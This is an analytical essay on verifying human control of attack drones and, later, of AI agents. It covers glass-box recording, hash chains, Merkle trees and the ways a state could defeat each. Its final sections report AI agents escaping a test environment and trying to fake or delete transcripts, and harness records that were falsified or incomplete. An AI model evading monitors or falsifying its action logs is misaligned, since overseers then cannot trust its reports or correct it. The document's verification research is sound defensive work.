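An enemy under attack can sometimes infer from a weapon's behaviour that no human approved the strike. Kallenborn suggests looking for reactions too fast for people. Suppose a truck drives out from under a bridge and a drone dives at it three tenths of a second later. An operator would have had to receive the picture, recognise the truck and send a command in that time, which is close to impossible over a link with any delay.

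However, the operator may have chosen the truck before it went under the bridge and told the drone to strike when it came out. To rule that out, an observer needs to know when the truck first became visible to the drone, not just when the drone dived. The owner can also defeat the test by programming a four-second pause before each attack. The pause removes some of the speed that makes autonomy attractive, so the threat of detection has some value even if nobody is caught. But the drone would still work when the enemy jams its radio, and one crew could still launch hundreds of them.

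The number of attacks in a short period can also suggest that humans are not approving each one. If 200 drones attack 200 moving vehicles within a minute, and each approval takes ten seconds, the attacker needs 34 operators. An army could have that many, and an enemy cannot count the people in a distant control room. The drones may also be following routes programmed in advance. Kallenborn therefore recommends watching whether they change their behaviour when something unexpected happens, which a fixed route cannot explain. Altmann looks for a swarm that splits into more independent groups than any plausible number of operators could direct. An owner can avoid suspicion by spreading the attacks over a longer period, or by keeping enough operators on duty to make human control look possible.

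Altmann treats these patterns as reasons to request an investigation. That seems right, because treating them as proof would cause false alarms, which make an agreement less worth keeping.

### Wreckage, messages and witnesses

*Sherlock Drone*, an article by Kallenborn and Marcel Plichta in the RUSI Journal, is about drone forensics, the study of captured and crashed drones. Kallenborn draws on it in his later essay to argue for checking weapons after use. Investigators have many drones to examine because Ukraine and Russia have both fielded more than a million and lose them in great numbers. They can combine the physical evidence with intercepted messages, military documents and witness accounts.

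| Evidence | What it supports | Innocent explanation | How the owner could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No radio receiver | Nobody approved the attack during the flight | A person chose a fixed target before launch | Fit a receiver and never use it |
| AI processor | The drone may be able to recognise targets | It only follows a target that an operator chose | Use an ordinary processor, or destroy the chip on impact |
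| No AI processor | The drone probably cannot pick out complex targets by itself | None needed, since this evidence favours the owner | Run simple target recognition on an ordinary processor |
| Flight log or video | What the drone saw and when it changed course | The log omits an approval that the operator's console recorded | Encrypt, alter or erase the data |
| Intercepted order | Commanders planned an autonomous attack | "Autonomous" referred to navigation, or to a test | Encrypt messages or give orders in person |
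| Doctrine and training | The armed force is preparing for autonomous attacks | It is preparing an option that it may never use | Keep the real instructions secret |
| Insider or witness | What crews did in practice | The person is mistaken or has a grudge | Tell few people about the autonomous mode |

A missing receiver is the best physical evidence on this list, and Kallenborn calls it strong evidence that a drone operated autonomously. But a person may still have selected the target before launch. A drone that hits a particular fuel depot may have been programmed to fly there, like an old cruise missile. If a drone without a receiver hits a truck that arrived after the launch, the evidence that no person selected the target is much stronger.

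Kallenborn also considers the lack of a specialised AI chip strong evidence that a weapon cannot act autonomously. The evidence seems weaker than that. Phalanx was choosing and engaging incoming missiles by itself in 1980, long before such chips existed, and Kallenborn himself points out that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets. A drone without an AI chip may be unable to tell a tank from a tractor, but it could still attack anything warm that moves.

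Getting useful data out of a wreck can be difficult. Investigators often know the parts and software of commercial drones, but military drones may be unfamiliar, encrypted or built to destroy themselves. Intercepts can be hard to use because the agency that holds them may not want to reveal how it got them. Baker notes that documents from an intelligence agency might also be fake, which is one reason nuclear treaties sometimes let international inspectors visit a suspected site.

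### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it has a target and then crashes into it. The Turkish state-owned company STM makes it. In 2020 it was in the arsenal of Libya's Government of National Accord, which had Turkish military support against Khalifa Haftar's forces.

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported that armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating soldiers. It added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

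The panel's wording is less definite than the many news stories that took it to mean a machine had attacked people without human control. "Programmed to" describes an ability, and the "or" leaves open which weapons hit which targets. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) also notes that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone.

The published evidence is thin too. The sentence about how the weapons were programmed has no footnote, and the annex on the Kargu-2 is an infographic. The panel cites confidential military sources, UN reporting, think-tank papers and social media for its wider account of the fighting. The panel's job was to investigate breaches of an arms embargo, and sending the Kargu-2 to Libya was a breach whether or not an operator approved each attack. Turkey had not given detailed answers to the panel's questions about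 arms supplies.

Ismail Demir, the head of Turkey's defence industry agency, rejected the allegation. According to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, he said such an attack was impossible because the Turkish Armed Forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order. Kallenborn reports that Demir nonetheless acknowledged that Turkish platforms could use the technology. Demir's answer concerned Turkish procedures, but the panel was describing an offensive by Libyan forces with Turkish advisers, and it did not identify who had launched the drones.

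According to EurAsian Times, STM's chief executive, Ozgur Guleryuz, also denied that the drone attacked autonomously and said that an operator had to press a button. But STM had claimed that the Kargu-2 could attack autonomously, according to George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021). In that article, Kallenborn says we know that the weapon can attack people autonomously but not whether it did. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), gives little weight to either side's statements because contractors exaggerate what their AI can do and a state that broke the rules would deny it.

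Wreckage could show that someone had sent Kargu-2s to Libya, but it would be much less useful for showing how they attacked, because a drone with manual and autonomous modes carries the parts for both. Soldiers in the convoy could describe the explosion, but they could not see whether somebody had pressed a button. To find out, investigators would have needed a trustworthy record from the drone or its control station, and the people who launched it had little reason to provide one.

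### Wreckage from Ukraine

Ukrainian investigators have been able to take actual drones apart. In June 2025 Ukraine's defence intelligence agency published its findings on the V2U, the Russian attack drone mentioned earlier. Hubina (2025) reported in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* that, according to the agency, the drone could search for and select targets by itself. It carried a Chinese minicomputer built around a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia module that can run AI software.

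Accounts differ on whether the V2U had parts for operator control. CSIS reports a finding that it had none. UNITED24 Media, describing the Ukrainian findings, reports that an operator could take control through a SIM card on a Ukrainian mobile network, and Calibre Defence lists a radio relay among the parts. The investigators may have examined different versions, since Russia was still changing how it used the drone. If so, a missing receiver in one wreck is good evidence only about that drone.

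CSIS also cites reports that V2Us flew where jamming blocked communications, selected targets independently and used visual markings to coordinate in groups. From these reports and the missing parts, it concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone in combat. The combined evidence is much more convincing than any one item, and stronger than anything the UN panel published about the Kargu-2. It would be more convincing if investigators outside Ukraine could examine the same wrecks and software.

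The Jetson computer is much weaker evidence. Calibre Defence notes that many companies use Jetsons, including the drone makers Helsing and Skydio. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that AI typically helps drones recognise and track targets or navigate the last stretch, rather than carrying out the whole process of finding, choosing and attacking them. The Shahed MS001, another Russian-operated drone, also has a Jetson. In 2025, Tom's Hardware relayed a Ukrainian military official's claim that this drone identifies targets by itself, but the presence of a Jetson is not enough to confirm that.

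Wreckage has been more useful for tracing suppliers. CSIS counted 705 AI-related components in Russian drones and found that US-based companies supplied 57% of the processors. Knowing where a processor came from can help a government enforce export controls, but it doesn't show who chose the target.

If a V2U drone used its SIM card to connect to a Ukrainian mobile network, the network's records might show investigators whether it was exchanging data when it attacked. If it wasn't, that would suggest nobody was controlling it at that moment. Evidence of data exchange wouldn't establish that a person chose the target, because an operator might have been watching the video while the drone chose it.

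## Recording every attack for later checking

The owner of a drone can collect much better evidence than an enemy examining wreckage, because it can film its own operators. But a rival has little reason to believe the film, since the owner might have edited it or made it after a complaint. In 2013 Gubrud and Altmann published a scheme, which Altmann restated in 2024, meant to rule out later changes while letting the owner keep the film to itself.

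### What the recorders store

At the control station, the owner records what the operator sees, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The recording starts just before the operator selects a target and runs until the order to fire or shortly afterwards. The weapon separately records its own data and the moment it launches a missile or fires a gun.

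The owner keeps all these recordings. A glass box at the station stores only the time of the order and a hash of the station's recording. Gubrud and Altmann call this pair a "use of force identifier". A second glass box on the weapon stores the time of the shot and a hash of the weapon's data. In Altmann's later version, the identifier consists of both hashes and both times. The boxes are called "glass" because their hardware and software are public, so each side can check what they do.

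Immediately after the attack, the station sends its identifier over the radio link to the weapon's glass box. If inspectors later find the identifier there, they know this station was in contact with this weapon at about the time of the attack.

The inspectors work for a treaty body, an international organisation that checks compliance. They visit periodically to copy the hashes and times from the boxes and to check that the boxes still work and are installed correctly. For more frequent access, Altmann suggests that stations send their codes to a national server for the treaty body to download. The treaty body asks for the full recordings only once they no longer matter to the fighting. Altmann expects the wait to last months, but probably not much more than a year.

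### One attack, from selection to audit

Suppose a reusable drone armed with a missile finds a truck on 4 March. The times below are invented, and the hashes are shortened to four characters.

| When | What happens | What the glass boxes store |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March, 14:01:52.0 | The operator marks the truck on the screen | Nothing yet, but the station is already recording |
| 14:02:07.0 | The operator orders the drone to fire | Station: 7F3A, order at 14:02:07.0 |
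| 14:02:08.1 | The drone launches its missile | Drone: C918, launch at 14:02:08.1 |
| 14:02:08.6 | The station's identifier reaches the drone | Drone: 7F3A, order at 14:02:07.0 |
| 25 March | Inspectors visit and copy the entries from both boxes | No change |
| 10 November | The treaty body asks for the recordings of this attack | No change |

The order came 1.1 seconds before the launch, so it could have caused it. When the state hands over the recordings, the treaty body runs the hash function on them and gets 7F3A and C918. These match the codes the boxes stored, which shows that nobody has changed the recordings since then. The auditors watch the video only after this check, to see whether a person marked the truck and gave the order.

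The state can't quietly lose the recording, because the treaty body already knows it existed.

### How many attacks to check

The treaty body could not watch every recording, so Altmann would let it choose attacks at random or ask for the recording of any attack that looked suspicious.

Random audits use the same formula as opening a sample of drones to look for missing receivers. If a fraction p of the recorded attacks lacked a human decision, the chance that s audits find at least one violation is about 1 − (1 − p)ˢ. With p = 5% and s = 60, the chance is about 95%.

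| Share of recorded attacks without a human decision | Chance that 60 audits find one | Audits needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

The number of audits needed to detect a given violation rate hardly depends on the total number of attacks, as long as that total is much larger than the sample. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026), Ukrainian troops logged 200,218 confirmed drone strikes in June 2026 alone, including enemy drones shot down. If 5% of that many attacks broke the rule, 60 audits would probably find at least one violation. If only 200 did, 60 audits would have a 6% chance of finding one. An enemy who noticed something odd about those 200 attacks could raise that chance by requesting audits of them.

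The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every violation they see. If they recognise only half, the chance that 60 audits expose a 5% violation rate falls from 95% to 78%. If they recognise one in ten, it falls to 26%. Violations could be particularly hard to recognise when an operator approves every request without looking.

More audits also mean more false alarms. If one honest recording in 1,000 is missing or corrupted, 60 audits have a 6% chance of finding at least one, and 300 audits have a 26% chance. An agreement that ended at the first bad file would not last long, so the treaty body would need to investigate the file before accusing anyone. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes a similar point about monitoring AI chips. Chips often fail, so losing contact with one is not reliable evidence of tampering.

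### Attacks without a record

The formula covers only recorded attacks, so the simplest way to cheat is to use a drone that leaves no record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that hashes and signatures cannot reveal the omission, because the remaining entries still pass every check.

Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register all their remotely operated weapons with the treaty body. They also argue that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive development and testing, which would be hard to hide. That argument has weakened, because a state that has already tested such weapons in combat has much less left to test in secret. Altmann wrote in 2024 that weapons able to search an area for targets did not yet exist, apart from possible early models, but Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* now describes autonomous weapons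 as causing daily casualties in the war in Ukraine.

Registration lets investigators check whether a wrecked drone's serial number is in the register, which is easier than working out whether somebody ordered an attack. If 2% of a state's drones are unregistered and its enemy recovers 150 random wrecks, the chance that at least one is unregistered is about 95%. However, the enemy could file off a serial number to fake a violation, so the treaty body would want to collect some wrecks itself.

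An enemy could also report an explosion and ask whether a matching record exists. In a large war, the time alone would not show whether that attack was recorded. At 6,600 strikes a day, one occurs about every 13 seconds, so an unrecorded attack would usually be close in time to a recorded one. The records would also need to include the place, which Gubrud (2014) mentions as a possibility in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*

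Ukraine's drone units have a reason to record their attacks because they earn points for confirmed hits and exchange those points for more drones. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that each claim needs at least two supporting videos. Ukraine counted 819,737 video-confirmed hits in 2025, and President Zelenskyy said that "we clearly record every single hit", according to Military Times (2026).

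Even this system has gaps. About 95% of drone units had joined it, according to *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered* (2026), so a state with a similar system could assign its autonomous attacks to units that hadn't joined. Units also have no reason to submit records of misses. Points would probably motivate crews less under a treaty, because the treaty's records could get them into trouble.

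### Staged recordings and wrong clocks

A hash shows that nobody has changed a recording, but the recording may have been false from the start. A drone could choose its own target while an operator presses a button just to be filmed, or while software adds a stock clip of somebody's hands. The state would have to prepare the fake before or during the attack, since a video made after a complaint would not match the stored hash. That requirement was a bigger obstacle in 2013, before AI could generate convincing video in bulk.

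Auditors could look for repeated footage. If a state staged every attack using 1,000 stock clips, 60 audited recordings would have more than an 80% chance of including a repeat. The test would fail if the state generated new video for each attack. Gubrud and Altmann say only that the evidence can be "made difficult to forge", and Altmann wrote in 2024 that cheating and countermeasures still needed systematic study.

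A state could also cheat by setting a drone's clock fast. Suppose the drone fires by itself at 14:02:05 and the operator gives the order two seconds later. If the drone's clock is five seconds fast, its glass box records the launch at 14:02:10, and the order appears to have come first. A slow clock could make an honest state look guilty. A clock that loses half a second a day is about ten seconds slow after three weeks. In the 4 March example, that would make the launch appear to come about nine seconds before the order.

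Neither version of the scheme discusses clock tampering. Inspectors who check the boxes could check the clocks too, but a small design change would help more. The station could send its identifier with the order to fire, instead of afterwards. The drone's glass box would then receive the identifier before the launch and could store the two events in a sequence that even a badly wrong clock would not change.

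The treaty body might also publish a new random number every hour for stations to include in their recordings, which would stop a state from preparing complete records days in advance. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a similar use of unpredictable codes to stop an AI chip's owner from requesting license renewals early.

### Drones that destroy themselves

A drone that explodes on its target destroys any glass box it carries, so Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the station before the attack, and that the station compute and store both hashes. He adds that the detailed rules still need to be worked out.

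This arrangement would also make cheap drones easier to cover, because the glass boxes could stay at the stations. No treaty body could regularly inspect a box on every drone in a war as large as the one in Ukraine. But it would provide no independent record from the weapon. In the missile example, inspectors could read the launch time from a box that had been on the drone. With an exploding drone, both hashes come from the station, so a state that can fake one there can probably fake the other.

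Reusable drones get shot down too, sometimes before inspectors have read their boxes. A state could claim this had happened to any drone with an embarrassing record. Inspectors could at least check whether drones were unusually likely to disappear after attacks the enemy had complained about.

Storing the recordings should be easy. At ordinary quality, a minute of video from two cameras takes up about 75 megabytes, so 200,000 attacks would need about 15 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. The hashes and times would need less than 10 megabytes.

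People can also check large numbers of recordings. BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* describes a Ukrainian team that analyses thousands of hits every day. The team judges whether a target was hit or destroyed, which is easier than judging whether a person chose the target. Published descriptions of the Ukrainian system cover the results of strikes and do not mention filming the operator's hands.

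### When the radio link fails

Neither version of the scheme deals with jamming, which gives an army its best reason to remove the human from the decision and also interrupts the evidence of human control.

In another version of the 4 March missile attack, the operator gives the order at 14:02:07.0 and the drone fires at 14:02:08.1, but an enemy jams the drone's receiver before the identifier is due at 14:02:08.6. The station has a record of the order and the drone has a record of the launch, but the drone does not have the identifier.

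Now suppose the jamming began a minute earlier. The operator can still watch the drone's video, because jamming the drone's receiver need not block its transmissions. No order can reach the drone, so it attacks by itself. The operator still presses the button at 14:02:07.0, to give the station something to record. Both boxes then contain the same kinds of entries as in the honest attack.

Suppose an army makes 10,000 attacks, including 100 staged ones like this. If 2% of the other 9,900 lose the link before the identifier arrives, 198 attacks that involved no violation will also lack one. Auditors who treated every missing identifier as proof of a violation would then be wrong about two-thirds of the time.

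Sending the identifier with the order would help here too. Any order that reached the drone would carry an identifier, so a launch without one would mean that the drone had fired without an order. This is not enough for an exploding drone, because Altmann's arrangement requires the drone to send its data to the station before the attack, and it cannot do so if jamming also blocks its transmissions. Once contact ends, the only evidence left is the wreckage and whatever witnesses saw.

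In some attacks, a human chooses the target and the machine completes the attack. An operator might select a truck while the link is working, then lose contact when the drone flies behind a hill, and the drone would steer itself for the last eight seconds. The recording would show a person choosing the truck, but not whether the drone hit that truck or switched to a bus.

If a treaty required drones to abort whenever they lost contact, any truck with a good enough jammer would be safe, and armies would be strongly tempted to break the rule. A treaty could instead let a drone that loses contact finish an attack on a target that a person had already selected, within a time limit. An eight-second limit, for example, would let a drone flying at 20 metres per second cover the last 160 metres. A longer limit would defeat more jammers, but would also make it easier to pass off an autonomous choice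 of target as the end of a human-ordered attack.

Both sides in Ukraine use drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot disrupt. The cable can carry both the order and the identifier, so an army that uses these drones has less need for autonomy and less excuse for missing records.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system for drones that have to work without a link. Before launch, the operator's side loads the drone with rules that its computer can run. The drone refuses any manoeuvre outside the rules, whether or not it has a link, and returns its records when it reconnects. According to the paper, this applies the commander's judgement to each engagement before the system acts. The records could show which limits the drone carried and how it applied them, but only if the drone survives to reconnect. If the drone finds a truck after losing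 contact, however, no person has chosen that truck. The proposal would therefore be better suited to a rule requiring commanders to limit the area and kind of target than to one requiring a human in the loop.

### Running the scheme

Altmann would model the treaty body on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which verifies the chemical weapons ban. He considers the alternative, having states inspect one another, less suitable for an international treaty. Governments have rarely agreed to independent verification lately. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, counted 17 new agreements with it in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

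States could start without a treaty. Altmann suggests they give their hashes to a trusted intermediary, which could later confirm that a recording was authentic. States also have some power as arms buyers. In August 2026 The Future Society proposed that African states use procurement rules to preserve evidence of harm and write contracts that require verification at delivery and after updates.

Altmann says that the database of identifiers would give an enemy no useful intelligence even if somebody broke into it. That is true of the hashes, but the times could show how many attacks an army was making and when it was busiest. Frequent downloads would make this information more valuable to a spy. The register would also reveal how many drones the state had, and inspectors would learn where its control stations were, which an enemy would want to know.

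The recordings show how good the cameras are and how crews work. Waiting a year before handing them over helps less in a long war, such as the one in Ukraine, which had lasted more than four years by mid-2026. Gubrud and Altmann would let the state reveal only selected details. Stations would then need to hash the parts of each recording separately, so that auditors could check some without seeing the rest. If a single hash covered the whole recording, blurring one corner of the picture would change the hash, and auditors could not verify what remained.

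Altmann expects the added cost to be negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining the weapons, because armed forces already record remote attacks and the necessary software is widely used. That seems right for large aircraft. If a glass box cost $100, it would add almost nothing to the cost of a $10 million aircraft but 20% to that of a $500 drone, which is another reason to keep the boxes at the stations. The inspectors might well cost more than the equipment.

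A 2020 technology assessment for the Bundestag, the German parliament, found that the recording scheme was not enough by itself, because states also need confidence about which weapons their rivals are developing, buying and storing. It described the records as a useful part of a wider system of inspections and information exchange. Gubrud and Altmann consider their full package of measures sufficient for weapons aimed at people and at targets of no strategic importance, but say that strategic threats may need stronger measures.

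No state is known to have tested the scheme. Later studies have mostly discussed the general problem. iPRAW's *Verifying LAWS Regulation* (2019), a four-page overview, expressly does not set out a verification system, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative sees "severe political challenges" in regulating AI-enabled weapons in detail. Altmann thinks the main obstacle is a lack of political will. He proposes starting with simulations, then running hardware tests modelled on exercises such as the UK–Norway Initiative, in which the two countries practised verifying the dismantling of nuclear warheads. An army could begin by hiding 50 autonomous attacks among 1,000 simulated ones and asking outside auditors to find them.

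## Tamper-evident logs and the problem of missing entries

An inspector who holds the hash of one recording can check whether that recording has been altered. But a state at war keeps a list of thousands of recordings, and it could drop, add or reorder items between inspections. A tamper-evident log is a list built so that outsiders can detect such changes, even though its keeper controls the computer that stores it.

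### Chaining the entries

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which each new code is computed from the new record and the previous code. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, write this as Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ), where Cᵢ is the new code, Cᵢ₋₁ is the previous code, Xᵢ is the new record, ‖ means "joined to", and H is the hash function.

We can show how this works with the toy hash from earlier, which numbers the letters, multiplies each number by its position, adds the results and keeps the last two digits. To extend the chain, we multiply the previous chain code by 3, add the new record's own code, and again keep the last two digits. Suppose operators approve attacks on a tank, a bus and a depot, and the state later wants the log to show a jeep instead of the bus.

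| Entry | Original record | Chain code | Edited record | Chain code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TANK (08) | 08 | TANK (08) | 08 |
| 2 | BUS (01) | 3 × 8 + 1 = 25 | JEEP (99) | 3 × 8 + 99 = 123, so 23 |
| 3 | DEPOT (22) | 3 × 25 + 22 = 97 | DEPOT (22) | 3 × 23 + 22 = 91 |

If the state changes only the word, anyone who repeats the calculation gets 23 where the log has 25. If it also replaces 25 with 23, the calculation for the third code gives 91 where the log has 97. The state therefore has to replace every code after the edit, including the newest.

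Nothing prevents it from doing that, and the rewritten chain is consistent. An inspector can detect the change only if they already know that the newest code used to be 97. The keeper therefore has to give the newest code to someone it does not control. That one code protects every entry before it and reveals nothing about them, so a state could even send it to its enemy. If the state sends the newest code every hour, whether or not it has attacked anything, the messages do not show how busy its drones are.

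Entries newer than the last lodged code remain unprotected. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited or deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The hash chain alone exposed the change at nine positions but not at the last entry, because there was no later entry to check it against. They also estimated that posting one code per 100 events to a blockchain, a public ledger held jointly by many computers, would cost $6,885 for 100,000 events on Ethereum itself and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At one event per second, posting at that interval leaves the keeper up to 100 seconds to rewrite its newest entries, long enough for a crew to see that it has hit a bus and change the record.

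### Proving one entry without showing the rest

To check a single entry in a hash chain, an auditor needs the hashes of all the entries after it. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining the hashes in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash, the root, is left.

Suppose the operators approve five more attacks, for eight in all. The rule for combining two codes is still to triple the left one, add the right one, and keep the last two digits.

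| Level | Codes |
|---|---|
| Records 1–8 | TANK 08, BUS 01, DEPOT 22, BOAT 15, TRUCK 86, RADAR 26, JEEP 99, TRAIN 65 |
| Pairs | 25 (records 1–2), 81 (3–4), 84 (5–6), 62 (7–8) |
| Fours | 56 (records 1–4), 14 (5–8) |
| Root | 82 |

An auditor who holds only the root, 82, asks for proof that record 6 is in the log. The state sends the word RADAR and three codes: 86, 62 and 56. The auditor calculates that RADAR gives 26, then works upwards:

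- 3 × 86 + 26 = 284, so 84
- 3 × 84 + 62 = 314, so 14
- 3 × 56 + 14 = 182, so 82

The result matches the root, so RADAR is in the log. If the state had sent the word BUS instead, the same steps would have ended at 07. (With two-digit codes, the state could hunt for three false codes that happen to give 82. With real hashes, this is not feasible.)

A second kind of proof shows that the state has only added to the log. Suppose the auditor also kept the root from when the log had six entries. That root combined 56 and 84 to give 52, since 3 × 56 + 84 = 252. The state now sends 56, 84 and 62. From the first two the auditor gets the old root, 52, and from all three the new root, 82. The same codes for records 1–4 and 5–6 fit both roots, so those six records have not changed. If the state had swapped the bus for a jeep in the meantime, the code for records 1–4 would have become 50, and the old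 root would have come out as 34.

A proof that one entry is included in a log of eight needs three hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. For n entries, the number is the base-2 logarithm of n, rounded up. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) measured proofs of 448 bytes for a log of 10,000 entries, or 14 hashes of 32 bytes each. A proof for a log of the 200,218 drone strikes that Ukraine recorded in June 2026 would need 18 hashes, or 576 bytes. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach produced a complete proof of about 3 kilobytes. A hash chain would have required 40 million hashes on average, or roughly 800 megabytes.

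Short proofs also help protect military secrets. An auditor investigating one disputed strike would receive the record of that strike and 18 codes that look meaningless, and would learn nothing about the other 200,217 records.

### Different logs for different auditors

A state could keep two logs, lodge a different code with each of two auditors, and show each auditor the chain that matches their code. Both chains would pass every check. Bindschaedler and colleagues forked a log in this way at ten different points. Neither the hash chain nor the Merkle tree revealed any of the forks, but comparing the forked logs with codes already posted in public revealed all ten.

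The auditors therefore have to compare the codes they receive, or the keeper has to publish each code where everybody sees the same one. Crosby and Wallach add that at least one auditor must be honest and every code must have some chance of being audited. A keeper who knows nobody will check a particular code can tamper with the entries it covers.

The best-known system of this kind, Certificate Transparency, serves companies that have good reason to distrust one another. A website proves its identity to a browser with a digital certificate issued by one of many companies called certificate authorities. A careless or hacked authority can issue a certificate for a bank's site to an impostor, who can then pose as the bank. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit their certificates to public Merkle-tree logs run by several organisations, and site owners watch the logs for certificates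 they never requested. In 2015 Google discovered this way that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued a certificate for google.com.

Log operators might also cheat by showing different histories to different people. Zhang notes that participants can detect this only if they compare roots outside the log. Some newer logs also have independent witnesses co-sign each new root. Among rival states, several governments could each check and sign the root of every participant's log.

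Certificate Transparency also benefits from browser enforcement, which would be much harder to copy. Chrome and Safari reject a new public certificate unless it comes with signed promises from the operators of at least two logs to include it. An authority gains little by keeping a certificate out of the logs, because the certificate then doesn't work in those browsers. A drone's explosive charge works whether or not anybody has logged the attack, unless the hardware ties firing to the log.

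### Attacks that never enter the log

The proofs so far concern integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the log's entries. Completeness means that the log contains every relevant event. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (October 2026) gives a short proof that integrity checks cannot establish completeness.

An AI agent might send two emails, both approved by a person, and log them. Or it might send the same two and a third that nobody approved, but leave the third out of the log. The log would have the same two entries in both cases, so its hashes and signatures would also be the same. Giving the newest hash to an outsider would not help, because the outsider would receive the same hash either way. An auditor who sees only this log must reach the same verdict in both cases, even though a person approved every email in only one of them. The auditor can be sure of avoiding error only by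 concluding that the evidence is insufficient.

The claim that a human approved every email an agent sent is easier to refute than to support, because one email shown to lack approval refutes it. Supporting it requires a record that the agent's operator does not write and that would have shown any violation. Accountants have long faced the same problem when testing whether a company's books are complete. They start from independent sources, such as confirmations from customers, and trace them into the books. For drone attacks, an auditor would have to start from the craters and look for each attack in the log.

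Even an outside record can leave doubt about whether a violation occurred. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, an agent's signed log lists three emails and passes every check, but the company's mail gateway shows four. The fourth may be a violation, or a person may have sent it from the same account.

The paper also cites *Hearsay*, in which Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied harnesses, the software that runs an AI agent, carries out its commands and records what happened. They added a hash chain to the record of a coding harness called aider, then made aider falsify the record as it ran. In 14 runs aider left out the AI model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 records passed the hash-chain check, because aider had calculated the hashes from entries that were already false.

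Meanwhile, a separate program had logged every message between aider and the model, every process that started, and every file that changed. The researchers compared this log with aider's own record, counting anything found only in the log as an omission and anything found only in aider's record as a fabrication. This comparison found all 28.

Dai and colleagues call this their easiest test, because they knew in advance what was false. In a harder test, they fixed the comparison rules before making any runs, and the outside log exposed 64 of 66 altered records with no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones. Writing such rules takes care, though. On another set of records, rules with only the exemptions named in advance would have flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, and the researchers reduced this to one only by adding exemptions after reading the records.

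Careful reading was a poor substitute for a second record. Panels of three people flagged 37% of 115 altered records, and the AI reader best at telling altered records from clean ones flagged 49%. A missing entry does not prove cheating, because unmodified software also omits entries. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left out commands or replies from the model in 19 of 28 runs when the researchers ran it exactly as released.

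The outside log worked because a harness has to contact the model, and the researchers could put a recorder at that point. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes numbering every message that passes such a recorder, so that a deleted message leaves a visible gap. A drone that chooses its own target doesn't have to contact anyone, so it can attack without using the recorded channel. That attack never receives a number, so its absence from the log leaves no gap. The closest substitute for an outside log of drone attacks is the enemy's record of explosions.

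### Recording approvals of AI agents' actions

Companies already face a civilian version of the problem when they let AI agents send emails, change software and operate other systems, and promise that a person approves the risky steps. An incident in 2026 showed why the agents should not control the evidence. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) recounts how OpenAI models got out of an isolated test environment and into other organisations' systems. Investigators documented attempts to fake, edit or delete parts of the transcripts.

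Brömme lists another danger, a mismatch between the action a person approved and the action the agent carried out. Suppose Alice reads and approves a software change, and the agent then adds a line before installing it. The log entry "Alice approved" is true, but she never saw the version the agent installed.

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by adding to the approval record a hash of the exact change Alice saw. A separate program, which holds the only password that can install software, recalculates the hash just before installing the change and installs it only if the hashes match. The Agent Flight Recorder does not block the action, but it stores the approval and the executed command in separate fields so an auditor can compare them afterwards.

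This method suits software because what Alice approves and what the agent installs are both files. It does not transfer easily to drones. An operator approves a picture of a truck, and two seconds later the drone's camera produces a different picture of the same truck, with a different hash. Another program would have to determine whether both pictures show the same truck, and a rival would have to trust that program.

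Approval logs can also contain decisions that nobody made at the time. Guarded Commits lets a system reuse an earlier approval when a new case is equivalent, or skip the human under a stated rule, and it records which of these happened. In a replay of past Wikipedia translations, the two shortcuts removed 25% of human reviews. In about 42% of the skipped cases, the result differed from what a person had decided. The researchers present this as a stress test, not a recommended setting. A treaty would still have to specify whether a reused approval counts as a human decision.

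Other designs differ mainly in who writes the record. Zhang's PunkGo system puts the log in a trusted core that the agent cannot alter and that can hold risky actions until a person approves them. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) seals the record of a whole agent session with a signature and an outside timestamp. In Sello, the protocol described in *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt and posts it to a public log, so the agent cannot forge the evidence.

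| Design | What exists | What tests showed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Guarded Commits* | A checking method, tried on past records | Reproduced all 252,386 stored hashes; sorted 999 synthetic plans into sound and faulty without error | No live deployment; fails if the agent can get the password |
| *Agent Flight Recorder* | A prototype | Exposed every edit, deletion, reordering and fork in synthetic logs | Does not aim at completeness; the few real agent runs included no approvals |
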